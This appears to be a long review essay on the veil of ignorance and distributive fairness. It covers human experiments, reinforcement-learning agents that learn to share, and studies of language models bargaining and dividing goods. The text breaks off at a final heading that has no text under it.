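*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which the two rules do conflict. In five online studies with 2,508 participants, groups of four players harvested trees from fields of different quality, with help from an AI assistant. Participants decided whether the assistant should help the worst-placed players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field was theirs. The other three players were computer programs, though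 in most of the studies participants believed they were people.

In four studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In the second, with 890 recruits, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6, enough to raise a 50% chance to 72%. The effect also appeared when participants knew that the others were computer programs, so concern for real people cannot be the whole explanation. The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the rules with "Principle A" and "Principle B". That study had only 235 recruits, but its result suggests that phrases such as "most disadvantaged" may have contributed to the effect.

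Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness matters more than caution behind the veil. In their first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. This comparison is biased towards fairness because people explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the worst-off will naturally mention fairness. The risk questions, by contrast, were about attitudes in general. Hörisch's private gamble is a better test because it matched the veil exactly, and its results suggest that people's choices mostly reflect caution.

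The researchers also assigned participants a new field and asked what they would choose in another round, which put some of them in the lucky forager's position that evening. In the second study, some people had chosen to help the worst-placed, had benefited from that choice, and now had a good field. Among them, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Part of this gap may reflect differences between the groups, because some people who knew they had a poor field probably chose the rule only for their own benefit. The extra round was also hypothetical, so participants gave up nothing by keeping to the rule, whereas a lucky forager has to hand over real food.

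### Offers in the ultimatum game

Ultimatum games show what people offer when they know their position and money is at stake. A 2004 review by Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average, and that responders refused 16% of offers. Most of that evidence came from students. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported that average offers in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia.

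Two of the societies were the Ache and the Hadza. The Ache offered about half on average, and nobody refused. The Hadza offered 40% in a large camp and 27% in small ones, and refused about a quarter of all offers. This fits the fieldwork, which suggests that Hadza sharing depends heavily on what other people demand. Across the fifteen societies, offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where making a living required cooperation beyond the family.

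An average offer of 40% is close to what a chooser behind the veil would want, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a wide range of customs would be nearly as good as the best one. If a coin toss assigned the roles and the players had square-root utility, a custom of splitting 10 units 6 to 4 would be worth 2.22 to each player before the toss, compared with 2.24 for an even split. Even the average Machiguenga division would be worth 2.17. Fear of refusal also gives proposers a selfish reason to be generous, even if they never imagine themselves as the responder.

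### The norms participants bring

Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had at most about $40 each at stake, yet they talked about hunger, crime and people who could not work. They seem to have been thinking about the society they lived in at least as much as about the money. The minimum incomes that North American groups chose averaged between $10,300 and $11,300 a year, just above the poverty line of about $10,000 that the experimenters had in mind. Polish groups chose a minimum of about $19,700 on average.

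The researchers found that students' backgrounds and attitudes did not predict which principle their group chose. This makes it less likely that the choice of a guaranteed minimum reflects the politics of one country or class. It could still reflect a norm that all the students had learned, such as the idea that nobody should starve but hard work should be rewarded.

Thinking behind a veil may draw out the norms of sharing that people already hold instead of replacing them. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* describes an experiment in which some participants stated their moral views behind a veil before they made their choices. They became less selfish but more divided, because people who already held different ideals of fairness moved further apart. Experimenters can hide which share of the money participants will get, but adult participants have already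 spent years learning how people around them share.

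## AI agents that learn to bargain from scratch

An AI agent trained by reinforcement learning needs no human text or examples of human conduct. It tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that brought higher rewards. In self-play, its partners are copies or past versions of itself, so any customs that appear must come from the game, the rewards and the learning rule.

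### One day in both roles

Self-play is not enough to put an agent behind a veil of ignorance, even though the same agent is lucky in half of its games and unlucky in the other half. In a single day of the forager game, for example, the agent first sees whether it is lucky and, if it is, decides how many units to give away. Its reward is the square root of what it eats.

Suppose the lucky copy gives 1 unit. Its own reward falls from 3.162 to 3, while the unlucky copy's rises from 0 to 1. If the learning rule credits each copy only with its own reward, the gift counts as a loss of 0.162. The unlucky copy's gain reinforces only that copy's own behavior, which was to do nothing. Over many games the agent learns to keep all 10 units when lucky, and its reward averages 1.581. It gets nothing half the time, but the learning rule doesn't connect that with what it did when lucky.

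Training against past versions leads to the same result, because keeping pays better whether the past version shares or keeps.

The agent learns to split the food if the learning rule credits it with both copies' rewards. It also learns to split if it must commit to one sharing policy for both foragers before the coin toss, because giving more on lucky days then means receiving more on unlucky ones.

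| What the agent adjusts | What the learning rule credits | Units it learns to give | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its gift, after seeing that it is lucky | Its own utility | 0 | 1.581 |
| Its gift, after seeing that it is lucky | Its own utility plus half its partner's | 2 | 2.121 |
| Its gift, after seeing that it is lucky | Its own utility plus all of its partner's | 5 | 2.236 |
| Its own rule, before the coin falls, against a past version | Its own average utility | 0 | 1.581 |
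| One rule for both foragers, before the coin falls | Its own average utility | 5 | 2.236 |

In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) distinguishes the payoff an agent expects before anything is drawn from the payoff it expects once it knows its type. Training an agent to maximize the first payoff does not guarantee the prior choice, since the agent in the fourth row maximizes its average over both roles and still keeps everything. In the last row, any change to the agent's rule also changes its partner's, as in the test a fully Kantian player applies in Alger and Weibull's model. *Kant-Q* (2026) presents a learning algorithm for Kantian equilibria in games where all players face the same choices.

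*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "veil of ignorance" for cases like the last row, such as programming household robots before anyone knows where each robot will work. The paper proves that when all members of a team receive the same payoff and no small change to their shared rule would improve it, no member can gain by departing from the rule alone, even by a large change. In one example, two self-driving taxis serve two groups of people, one that needs a ride home and another that needs a ride to work. If the taxis are identical and follow the same rule, the best they can do is each toss a coin, so half the time they both go to the same place, but neither taxi can improve on this by changing its behavior alone.

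Foragers who each receive the sum of both utilities are a team in this sense, so an even split is stable for them, but not for foragers who each receive only their own utility. Emmons and colleagues note that developers often train several agents with one set of parameters. This saves effort, but it does not lead the agents to share with each other unless the learning rule also credits an agent for what its partner receives.

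Shared rules can also have drawbacks. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies* (2021) describes simulated pursuers that hunt as a team. When all of them had to follow the same policy, they spread their captures evenly. But slow pursuers need to specialize to catch anything, and a shared policy prevents that.

An agent may not need full credit for its partner's reward. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) gives a method for calculating how much reward agents must exchange before a social dilemma disappears. If the foragers can only split evenly or keep everything, and each passes a fixed fraction of its reward to the other, splitting is better once that fraction reaches 29%. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) studies an agent that holds all the food while its partner can only wait. The analysis suggests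 an agent motivated only by its own energy level will not share. With full "empathy", which ties its motivation to its partner's energy level, the agent learned to pass food when the partner most needed it.

Concern for others during training can also affect how agents behave after that concern is removed. In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), agents trained with randomly varying degrees of concern for one another's rewards learned to reciprocate, and they continued to do so in tests where they had no such concern.

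### Holding out for half

Agents who care only about their own reward can still learn to divide things evenly if they meet repeatedly. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, showed this for the ultimatum game using Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how valuable each action has proved in each situation. After every round, the agent updates the value of the action it took:

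new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value in the next situation)

The learning rate, α, determines how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor, γ, weights future rewards, as δ does for the foragers.

Two agents repeatedly divide 1 unit and take turns as proposer. The proposer offers 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8, and the responder sets one of the same three amounts as the least it will accept. Each agent has one table for proposing and another for responding, and its choice depends on the previous round's offer and demand. In 1% of rounds it acts at random. When the learning rate α is 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, most pairs settle on offering and demanding 0.5. The others settle on 0.3, and pairs rarely change once they have settled.

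Holding out for a fair offer benefits a responder only if it is patient enough. Suppose the customary offer is 0.3, and a responder holds out for 0.5 until the proposer gives in after n refusals. The responder gains if γⁿ is greater than 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. At a γ of 0.9, it gains if the proposer gives in within four refusals, but at 0.1 it loses after even one. With γ still at 0.9, a low offer of 0.1 raises the limit to fifteen refusals, while at 0.45 the responder only breaks even after one. In the simulations, nearly all pairs became fair when the low offer was 0.1, but only about half did when it was 0.45.

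Short-sighted agents settled on 0.3. Patient agents with a high learning rate lost their past experience too quickly for fair offers to become stable. Even the successful pairs needed about 60,000 rounds to stop making deals that failed, and the researchers measured the outcome after 100 million. The model can show that reward is enough to produce fair offers, but people must learn fairness in some faster way.

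Zheng and colleagues obtained much the same results when one agent always proposed and the other always responded, so the even split in these simulations does not come from uncertainty about roles. André and Baumard's model predicts an uneven split when roles are fixed, because its responders need a chance of becoming proposers elsewhere. In the simulations, a responder has only one partner and can teach that partner to offer more.

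There are two further reasons to doubt that the agents make anything like a prior choice. First, their reward equals the amount they receive, so if they take turns, someone behind the veil would have no preference between a custom of offering 0.3 and one of offering 0.5. Second, the agents' two tables seem to work separately. In Zheng and colleagues' analysis, a proposer who keeps 0.7 values this custom at 0.7/(1 − γ), or 7 when γ is 0.9. This would be the value of proposing in every round, but an agent who takes turns gets only 0.3 when it responds.

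### What the proposer can see

The agents became fair partly because they pursued reward, and partly because each had a permanent partner and a record of that partner's last demand. Zheng and colleagues therefore claim too much when they conclude that the agents' own pursuit of reward can explain fairness without any outside factor.

Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, tested how much fairness depends on what agents can see of the previous round. They kept the roles fixed and used the same offers, with α at 0.1 and γ at 0.9. When both agents care only about their payoffs and can see the whole previous round, about 85% of offers and demands are fair. When the proposer can see only its own last offer, fairness disappears and both agents settle on 0.3. A responder gains less by refusing in this case, because a proposer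 that can't see the last demand can't learn to treat a partner who has just held out differently from one who gave in. Reputation plays a similar part in Nowak, Page and Sigmund's evolutionary model.

Fair offers returned when the responder also cared about fairness. Zhang and colleagues modeled this concern by giving agents a second table, which records a bonus for every round in which both receive the same amount. A weight between 0 and 1 determines how much this table counts compared with the table of payoffs. When the responder's weight and bonus were high enough, even a selfish, poorly informed proposer learned to offer half.

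When both agents valued equality and saw the whole previous round, responders behaved less predictably. At an equality weight of 0.2, they mostly demanded half. At 0.5, proposers always meant to offer half, and most responders became willing to accept 0.3, so the deal still went through when a proposer made a low offer by accident. At 0.8, most responders demanded half again. As the weight approached 1, they demanded 0.3, half and 0.8 about equally often. Responders no longer had any reason to avoid a refusal, because it leaves both agents with nothing, which counts as equal.

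Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, find a similar pattern in other games. Agents that retain past experience and value the future learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to repay trust. In an ultimatum game played on a grid, agents that adjusted their offers by Q-learning became fairer than agents that imitated successful neighbours, which is the rule most evolutionary models use.

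But learning can also coordinate a group in a way that disadvantages one member. In the El Farol game, people choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. Q-learning agents can learn to use the bar efficiently, but in the best-coordinated cases most agents keep to a fixed choice while one "pathetic individual" keeps switching, which benefits every agent except itself. If the agents had agreed on a rule before anyone knew who would be in that role, they could at least have taken turns in it.

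The same review acknowledges that researchers have hardly tested these models directly against human behaviour, and that other models of imperfect reasoning may fit the evidence equally well. It also describes the choice of what agents can perceive as a central problem. Fair offers disappear when the proposer has less information, which supports this view.

### Commitments and mediators

Repetition cannot help agents who know which round will be their last. They may do better with other mechanisms, such as contracts and mediators, which *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, lists alongside repetition.

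*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that can bind themselves to a joint plan. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all commit, the environment makes them carry out the plan. Otherwise, each acts freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while agents that learned independently defected, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

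Another game from Zhu and colleagues is closer to the foragers' situation. If one player yields, it loses 1 and the other gains 2, but if both yield or neither does, they get nothing. Any plan for a single round leaves at least one player no better off, so two selfish players have no single-round plan they would both agree to. When the agents could make commitments covering several rounds, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round, while independent learners got nothing.

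The foragers, too, would need a longer contract if they signed it after seeing who was lucky. The lucky forager needs about 1.4 further days of sharing to make up for today's gift, so the contract must cover at least three days in total. A contract signed before the coin toss works even if it covers only one day.

Zhu and colleagues' agents are self-interested, but their learning rule, unlike ordinary independent learning, accounts for how a proposal affects the other agents' willingness to commit. In one version, a penalty during training also discourages proposals that would leave anyone worse off.

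*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) studies which agent should hold the better position. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, one agent leads each round and the other copies its action. If the leader cooperates, it gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader defects, it gets 3 and the follower loses 2. An agent with an equal chance of either role would want leaders to cooperate, because it would then average 1.5 a round instead of 0.5, but once it becomes the leader, it gets more by defecting.

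Taking turns as leader did not solve this. Each game lasts four rounds, so cooperation can break down from the last round backward, as it does for foragers who know which day is their last together. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi therefore added a mediator that learns whom to appoint as leader to make the lowest total payoff as high as possible, which is the maximin rule. The mediator records past rewards, so it can reappoint agents who led fairly. With this incentive alone, leaders learned to act fairly in every round except the last. When the mediator could also threaten to transfer rewards at the end, the outcome was close to the fairest possible.

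The agents under this mediator stay selfish. They act fairly because the researchers gave the mediator a fair goal and some power over the agents, so the experiment shows more about how to enforce a fair rule than about how one arises.

### One contract for unequal agents

Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, study agents with lasting differences in ability that the principal, such as an employer, cannot observe. The principal offers all agents the same contract, which lets them keep a share of what they produce, and agents can refuse it.

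In the Coin Game, where two agents collect coins on a grid, a principal that learned only to maximize its own profit offered such poor terms that production collapsed, leaving the three with a total of 3.4 units. When the researchers penalized the principal for differences in wealth, the total rose to 45.5 and the poorest of the three had 14.7. A simple contract that always gave agents two-thirds of what they produced reached the same total but divided it less equally, leaving the poorest with 11.2.

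In a more complex game, where agents also trade and build houses, the best result came with a much smaller penalty. The poorest party then had 75.5 units, compared with 38.3 under the two-thirds contract. But there were only five training runs, and their results varied widely.

This protects the less able agent against a permanent disadvantage, as a chooser behind a thick veil would want. But neither agent chose the protection, and the more able one would have had no reason to choose it.

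Tłuczek and colleagues also found that a principal who valued only equality could meet that goal just as well by offering terms that everyone refuses, since all parties would then be equally poor. Zhang and colleagues' responders had the same problem when they valued only equality. Someone behind the veil would have no reason to prefer equal poverty, because they want to do well in whatever position they get.

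### Learning to insure

No published study seems to have trained reinforcement learners to insure one another against random income, although this is the foragers' basic problem. John Armstrong (2026) studies mutual insurance theoretically in *An ergodic theorem for multi-period mutual insurance*. He considers large populations whose members face independent risks and make contracts that no group in the same situation would want to leave. As the population grows, the contracts come to treat everyone in the same situation alike. He does not examine whether agents could find such contracts by trial and error.

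Studies of food sharing come closest to testing whether agents share more when their luck changes often, though neither of the two described here does so. In *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated foragers have a reason to gather around a campfire at night, and they learn to exchange resources by dropping them and picking up what others drop. Reciprocity is the main reason the exchange lasts, but something like tolerated theft also appears, even though the agents cannot fight. *Generosity, selfishness and exploitation as optimal greedy strategies for resource sharing* (2019) finds that individual agents can learn to share generously without a population evolving over generations.

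With a discount factor of 0.9, two foragers can sustain an even split only if whoever is lucky today has less than about a 92% chance of being lucky tomorrow. An experimenter could test this by raising that chance gradually and recording when the agents stop splitting evenly. The agents might fail to share even when the chance is low, because never sharing is also an equilibrium and they could settle on it first. A second group, whose learning rule credits each agent with both payoffs, should still split evenly when the same forager is lucky every day.

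## Language models that bargain

Unlike agents that learn to bargain from scratch, a language model has already learned many human customs before it starts to bargain. Its developers first train it to predict human writing, which is full of haggling, sharing and arguments about justice. They usually then train it to give answers that people rate as helpful. If such a model offers half of what it has, it may be repeating a human norm, so the offer is weak evidence about whether that norm would have arisen without people.

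Researchers can also reward a model for the deals it makes, and this later training could strengthen or erode the inherited norms. Singh (2026), in *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, summarizes earlier results. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute fairness in language models' bargaining to the original training on text. Lewis and colleagues found that training on reward destroyed the balance between the two sides in Deal or No Deal, a game in which players negotiate how to divide items. Chawla and colleagues later found that selfish training does not always do this, and that a suitable sequence of training tasks can restore nearly equal outcomes.

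### Principles chosen behind a veil

In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents in place of students. The agents favoured the same principle as people, the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, but much more uniformly. Their judgments also depended on the underlying language model and the language of their persona descriptions.

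The models' agreement with people is weak evidence about the veil. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's results and a large literature on Rawls have been in print for decades, and the models have probably learned from some of this work. The effect of language also suggests that the models got their choices from human writing, since someone reasoning only from the information behind the veil would have no reason to choose differently in German.

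In *Fairness Behind the Veil*, a 2025 workshop poster, Dong, Ma and colleagues offered four open models a choice of societies, each with a high and a low income, and told them that chance would decide which income they got. If the two incomes are equally likely, the best choice depends on the chooser's risk aversion, as it does for Harsanyi's observer.

| Society | High and low income | Best if the utility of income x is |
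|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 and $10,000 | x |
| B | $60,000 and $30,000 | √x or log x |
| C | $50,000 and $35,000 | −1/x |
| D | $40,000 for everyone | −1/x³, or under the maximin rule |

All four models avoided society A. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 favoured B or C, while Phi-4 consistently chose D. Because D is the most equal society and also has the best-paid poor, Phi-4's choice could reflect either extreme caution or a preference for equality for its own sake.

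A second survey suggests that attractive labels influenced the models' choices a good deal. Dong and colleagues gave each society a low, moderate or high level of mobility, meaning the chance of rising from the low income to the high one. Mobility makes no difference in D, since everyone there earns the same. Yet of 400 answers, 145 picked D with high mobility, 45 picked it with moderate mobility and none picked it with low mobility.

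In the third survey, the researchers told the models their starting position and asked whether they would move. Only C was now labeled as having high mobility, and the models chose it in two-thirds of their answers and D in about 5%. When they answered as someone earning $100,000 in A, they chose to stay only 8 times out of 100, although nobody in the other societies earned more than $60,000. Knowing their position changed the models' choices, but hardly in the way self-interest would predict.

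Risk aversion strongly influences choices behind the veil, and a developer can set how risk-averse a language model is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and different amounts of risk. All twelve were risk-averse, to a degree that varied with the company that made them. Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned an open model (trained it a little further) to have a particular level of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the target. In principle, a developer could use this method to change a model's choice from society B to society D without teaching it anything about justice.

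Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, is more hopeful about what models could contribute. Rawls's parties have to forget who they are, but a model has no single class, sex or nationality to forget, and it has learned from the writing of many kinds of people, which Neuman calls a "view from everywhere". The draft describes tests without giving results, but it is useful on what would count as evidence. A model that recommends redistribution might be reasoning about the worst-off, or it might be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the views of the educated professionals who wrote much of it, or using the inclusive language that later training rewards. Neuman proposes comparing models before and after that later training, and asking about invented groups such as the Orins, Belans and Taves so that a model cannot rely on familiar associations.

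A model that passed these tests would still differ from an earlier self. The forager who makes a pact in the morning will be lucky or unlucky by evening, and Rawls's parties must live under the rules they choose, but a model that recommends a tax rate will never pay the tax. It is more like Hume's judicious spectator, who judges other people's affairs. Neuman adds that this could change as models become agents with lasting goals, because they might then gain or lose from a rule.

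### Recognizing an equal division

A model may endorse a principle and still fail to apply it. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B) for the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. They compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same problems in a 2007 study.

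In one problem, three people, here called Ann, Bob and Carol, must share three goods and 5 units of money. The table shows what each good is worth to each person.

| | First good | Second good | Third good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| **Bob** | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| **Carol** | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If Ann gets the first good, Carol the third, and Bob the second and all the money, each ends up with 45. This division was proposed by 55% of the people. GPT-4o proposed it in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, and the other two models never did. The largest possible total is 140, only 5 more than in the equal division, and it requires giving Carol two goods and Ann none.

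When the researchers instead offered a menu of possible divisions, GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. So these two models could recognize an equal division but rarely constructed one. Part of the reason, judging from the models' explanations, is that they tended to hand out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, and often compared numbers wrongly. Newer models may well have overcome these weaknesses. But poor arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini and Llama almost never picked the equal division even from a menu, and Gemini usually picked the one with the largest total.

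Hosseini and Khanna also made the model one of the recipients of the goods. People's answers had not changed significantly when they were recipients themselves, but the models' answers changed, sometimes in their own favour and sometimes against it. A rule chosen in advance has to stay the same whichever position one ends up in, and these models did not apply the same rule in both positions.

### Bargaining with inherited habits

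In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded coloured chips. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between $0.10 and $1.00. The researchers recruited 216 people in 2025 or earlier and gave the same starting chips to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of Bayesian agents. The two language models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. They estimated the other players' values from the trades those players accepted and refused, and proposed the trade they expected to gain the most from.

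| | Share of the possible gains from trade | Typical proposal |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54–69%, like GPT-4o | About as many chips offered as requested |
| GPT-4o | 54–69%, like people | More chips offered than requested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% | More chips offered than requested |
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% | Fewer chips offered than requested |

The people and GPT-4o did about equally well by different means. The people made even-handed proposals that other people often refused, while GPT-4o made offers that its partners readily accepted. Some of its offers gave up five chips for every chip requested, and many would have left it worse off. A chooser behind the veil would not recommend this kind of generosity, because the model gives things away without finding out who values them most. Qian and colleagues suggest that it may have learned this from training on cooperative dialogues,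 which rewards agreement.

The human custom of trading one chip for one chip did not guarantee equal gains either. If a green chip is worth $0.50 to each of us, and you value a blue chip at $0.20 while I value it at $0.90, then trading your blue chip for my green one gains you $0.30 and me $0.40. If I value the blue chip at $0.55, I gain only $0.05. The custom is closer to Sugden's rule at the crossroads, because nobody has to know how much the other person gains.

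More recent models use equal division in a similar way. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, paired agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash. Two agents draw on a common stock of materials to complete private projects. For example, a project might turn 3 units of wood and 2 of stone into 50 points. Each agent can send up to five messages before they place their orders. If their combined orders exceed the stock of any material, both get nothing. The researchers ran 720 games of four rounds each.

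The agents ordered equal amounts of a shared material in 12.5% of rounds, and in 48.8% of those rounds another plan would have earned more points in total. In a further experiment with one pair of models, the researchers showed both agents each other's projects from the start, and the share of rounds with an equal but wasteful split fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. An agent committed to equality would have had no reason to abandon it on learning what its partner needed, so the even split seems to have been mainly a response to not knowing the partner's needs. That response is sensible when neither agent can tell who would benefit more from the next unit.

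The agents rarely took turns at having the better position. Suppose the best plan gives one agent 100 points and the other 20, while an equal split gives each of them 40. If they take turns, each averages 60, and both would choose this before knowing who would go first. But the higher score switched from one agent to the other between only 16% of consecutive rounds, and it switched every round in only 2% of the four-round games. In some games the agents had no need to take turns because their projects did not conflict, but turn-taking would have been useful in many others.

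The agents also broke agreements. They abandoned one in 17% of all rounds, and in 42% of the rounds in which they ordered too much, according to labels that another language model assigned to the conversations. Sometimes the agent that had proposed a split worked out a new plan and ignored its own proposal. Sometimes it noticed a more profitable order and placed that one instead, as the lucky forager is tempted to do in the evening. Showing the agents each other's projects barely reduced the problem. The labels agreed only moderately well with people's judgments, but they suggest that these agents are far from resolute choosers.

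Early generosity is also a poor guide to how models respond to one another over time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested models in the public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to put into a common fund that benefits everyone. Eight of the eleven models contributed about as much as people do in the first round, but none did in the last. In simulations of people who give only if others give, contributions fell from 48% of what players had to 7%. Seven of the models instead gave more at the end than at the start, and only one gave less.

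Someone behind the veil would welcome that, since everyone gains when all contribute, but would be less happy with how the models used punishment. Letting people pay to punish others usually raises contributions, but among the models it lowered final contributions in four of the nine cases the researchers could compare. Contributions fell most among the models that spent most on punishment, which had learned that people punish but apparently not when punishment helps.

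None of these studies tested the same models in both a veil exercise and a bargaining game, so they don't directly measure how far models act on the principles they state. The closest evidence is mixed. GPT-4o preferred equal divisions when it could pick them from a list, but in the chip game it made lopsided offers to its own disadvantage. The agents in Yao and colleagues' game could agree on a plan in conversation and then order something else.

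### What a reward for good deals teaches

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a buyer and a seller haggle over one item. Each knows only their own limit. If the seller will take no less than $40 and the buyer will pay no more than $100, any price in between benefits both, and they have $60 of gains to divide. A price of $70 divides the gains evenly, while a price of $90 gives the seller $50 and the buyer $10.

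Five leading models negotiated against one another 15,000 times, as both buyer and seller. The most successful model opened with a demand far above the item's cost and then conceded slowly. It won the largest share of the gains and also closed the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did badly on both measures as a buyer, so inherited politeness did not even lead to more agreements.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller models in two stages. First, the models imitated example negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Next, the researchers rewarded them for their results against a fixed opponent. The models closed more deals again but lost some of the share they had gained. Training on reward made them more willing to concede because the reward was the same for walking away from a bad deal and accepting a deal at a loss.

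*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) reports the opposite result for its largest models. Tabacof and Joglekar trained four versions of the open model Gemma 4 as sellers, with 2.3, 4.5, 12 and 31 billion parameters. The seller and buyer negotiate a contract with 7 to 10 terms. They have opposite interests in some terms, such as the price. For others, each side has its own favourite option, and a term may matter more to one side than to the other. Each side's utility runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best. The seller's reward is its own utility if there is a deal, regardless of the buyer's utility, and −0.3 if there is none, minus small penalties for badly formatted messages and for prolonging the negotiation.

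During training, the buyers were two OpenAI models that were not being trained. In the test, each seller negotiated with each of two new buyers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra, in 64 scenarios from each of nine kinds of business, for a total of 1,152 negotiations. The researchers also varied the learning rate, which determines how far each training step changes the model. They trained sellers of every size at a base rate for 104 steps. In separate runs, they trained every size at three times that rate and tested those sellers after 56 steps.

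At the base rate, the scores of the two largest sellers rose by 0.063 and 0.078 compared with their untrained versions. The 4.5-billion-parameter model gained 0.023, and the smallest gained almost nothing. These scores include failed negotiations. The next table covers only scenarios where both the trained and the untrained seller reached a deal, and shows who lost as the sellers gained. Because of rounding, the columns do not always add up exactly.

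| Seller's size | Learning rate | Change for seller | Change for buyer | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | Base | +0.025 | −0.013 | +0.011 |
| 4.5 billion | Base | +0.024 | 0.000 | +0.024 |
| 12 billion | Base | +0.065 | −0.057 | +0.008 |
| 31 billion | Base | +0.078 | −0.072 | +0.005 |
| 2.3 billion | Tripled | +0.034 | −0.011 | +0.023 |
| 4.5 billion | Tripled | +0.088 | −0.055 | +0.033 |
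| 12 billion | Tripled | +0.077 | −0.042 | +0.035 |
| 31 billion | Tripled | +0.080 | −0.039 | +0.042 |

At the base rate, the buyer's loss equalled 88% of the 12-billion seller's gain and 93% of the 31-billion seller's. The total did not detectably change for either, so these sellers had mostly learned to take a larger share of the same gains. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss was about half of the seller's gain (55% and 48%), and the total rose. For both sellers at both rates, at least three-quarters of the seller's gain came from terms such as price, on which the two sides' interests conflict. Changing one of these terms can still raise the total if the seller cares about it more than the buyer does. For example, if the seller gains 0.10 from earlier payment and the buyer loses 0.04, the total rises by 0.06.

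Someone who had an equal chance of being the buyer or the seller, and did not mind risk, would care only about their combined gain. That person would gain less than 0.003 a deal from training the 31-billion model at the base rate and 0.021 from training it at the tripled rate, although the seller gained about 0.08 in both cases. A risk-averse person would also dislike the wider gap between the two positions. The transfer from buyer to seller may still have been fair, because the untrained sellers may have been conceding too much, as GPT-4o did with its chips.

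The two largest sellers trained at the tripled rate also adopted the tactic that had won most in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. The 31-billion seller named specific terms in its first message in 99.7% of negotiations, up from 26% before training. Its opening terms would have been worth 0.757 to it if accepted unchanged, and its final deals were worth 0.135 less. But the 4.5-billion seller, which gained the most overall at that rate, opened this way in only 21% of negotiations, so training must have taught something besides a hard opening.

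Stronger training did not always improve the combined outcome for both sides. The researchers trained another 2.3-billion seller at ten times the base rate. On agreed deals, it gained 0.105 and the buyer lost 0.105, leaving the total unchanged. Most of its overall improvement came against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, so it had probably learned the weaknesses of particular opponents.

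Tabacof and Joglekar trained each seller only once and chose how to break down the gains after seeing the results, so the difference between the two rates could partly be due to chance. They also trained only sellers. If training buyers helped them and hurt sellers by the same amounts, two firms that both trained their 31-billion-parameter models at the base rate would each gain about 0.078 from their own training and lose about 0.072 to the other's. Nearly all the benefit would cancel out, but each firm would still have a reason to train.

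In both training experiments, the opponents were fixed and each negotiation was separate. A buyer could not remember a greedy seller and refuse to deal with it the next day, as a forager can refuse a partner who kept the food. The experiments therefore show what a model learns when it has a position and nobody can punish it later for how it negotiated. They do not test whether training would lead to the prior choice if models often changed positions or kept the same partner.

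### Training a model against its own copy

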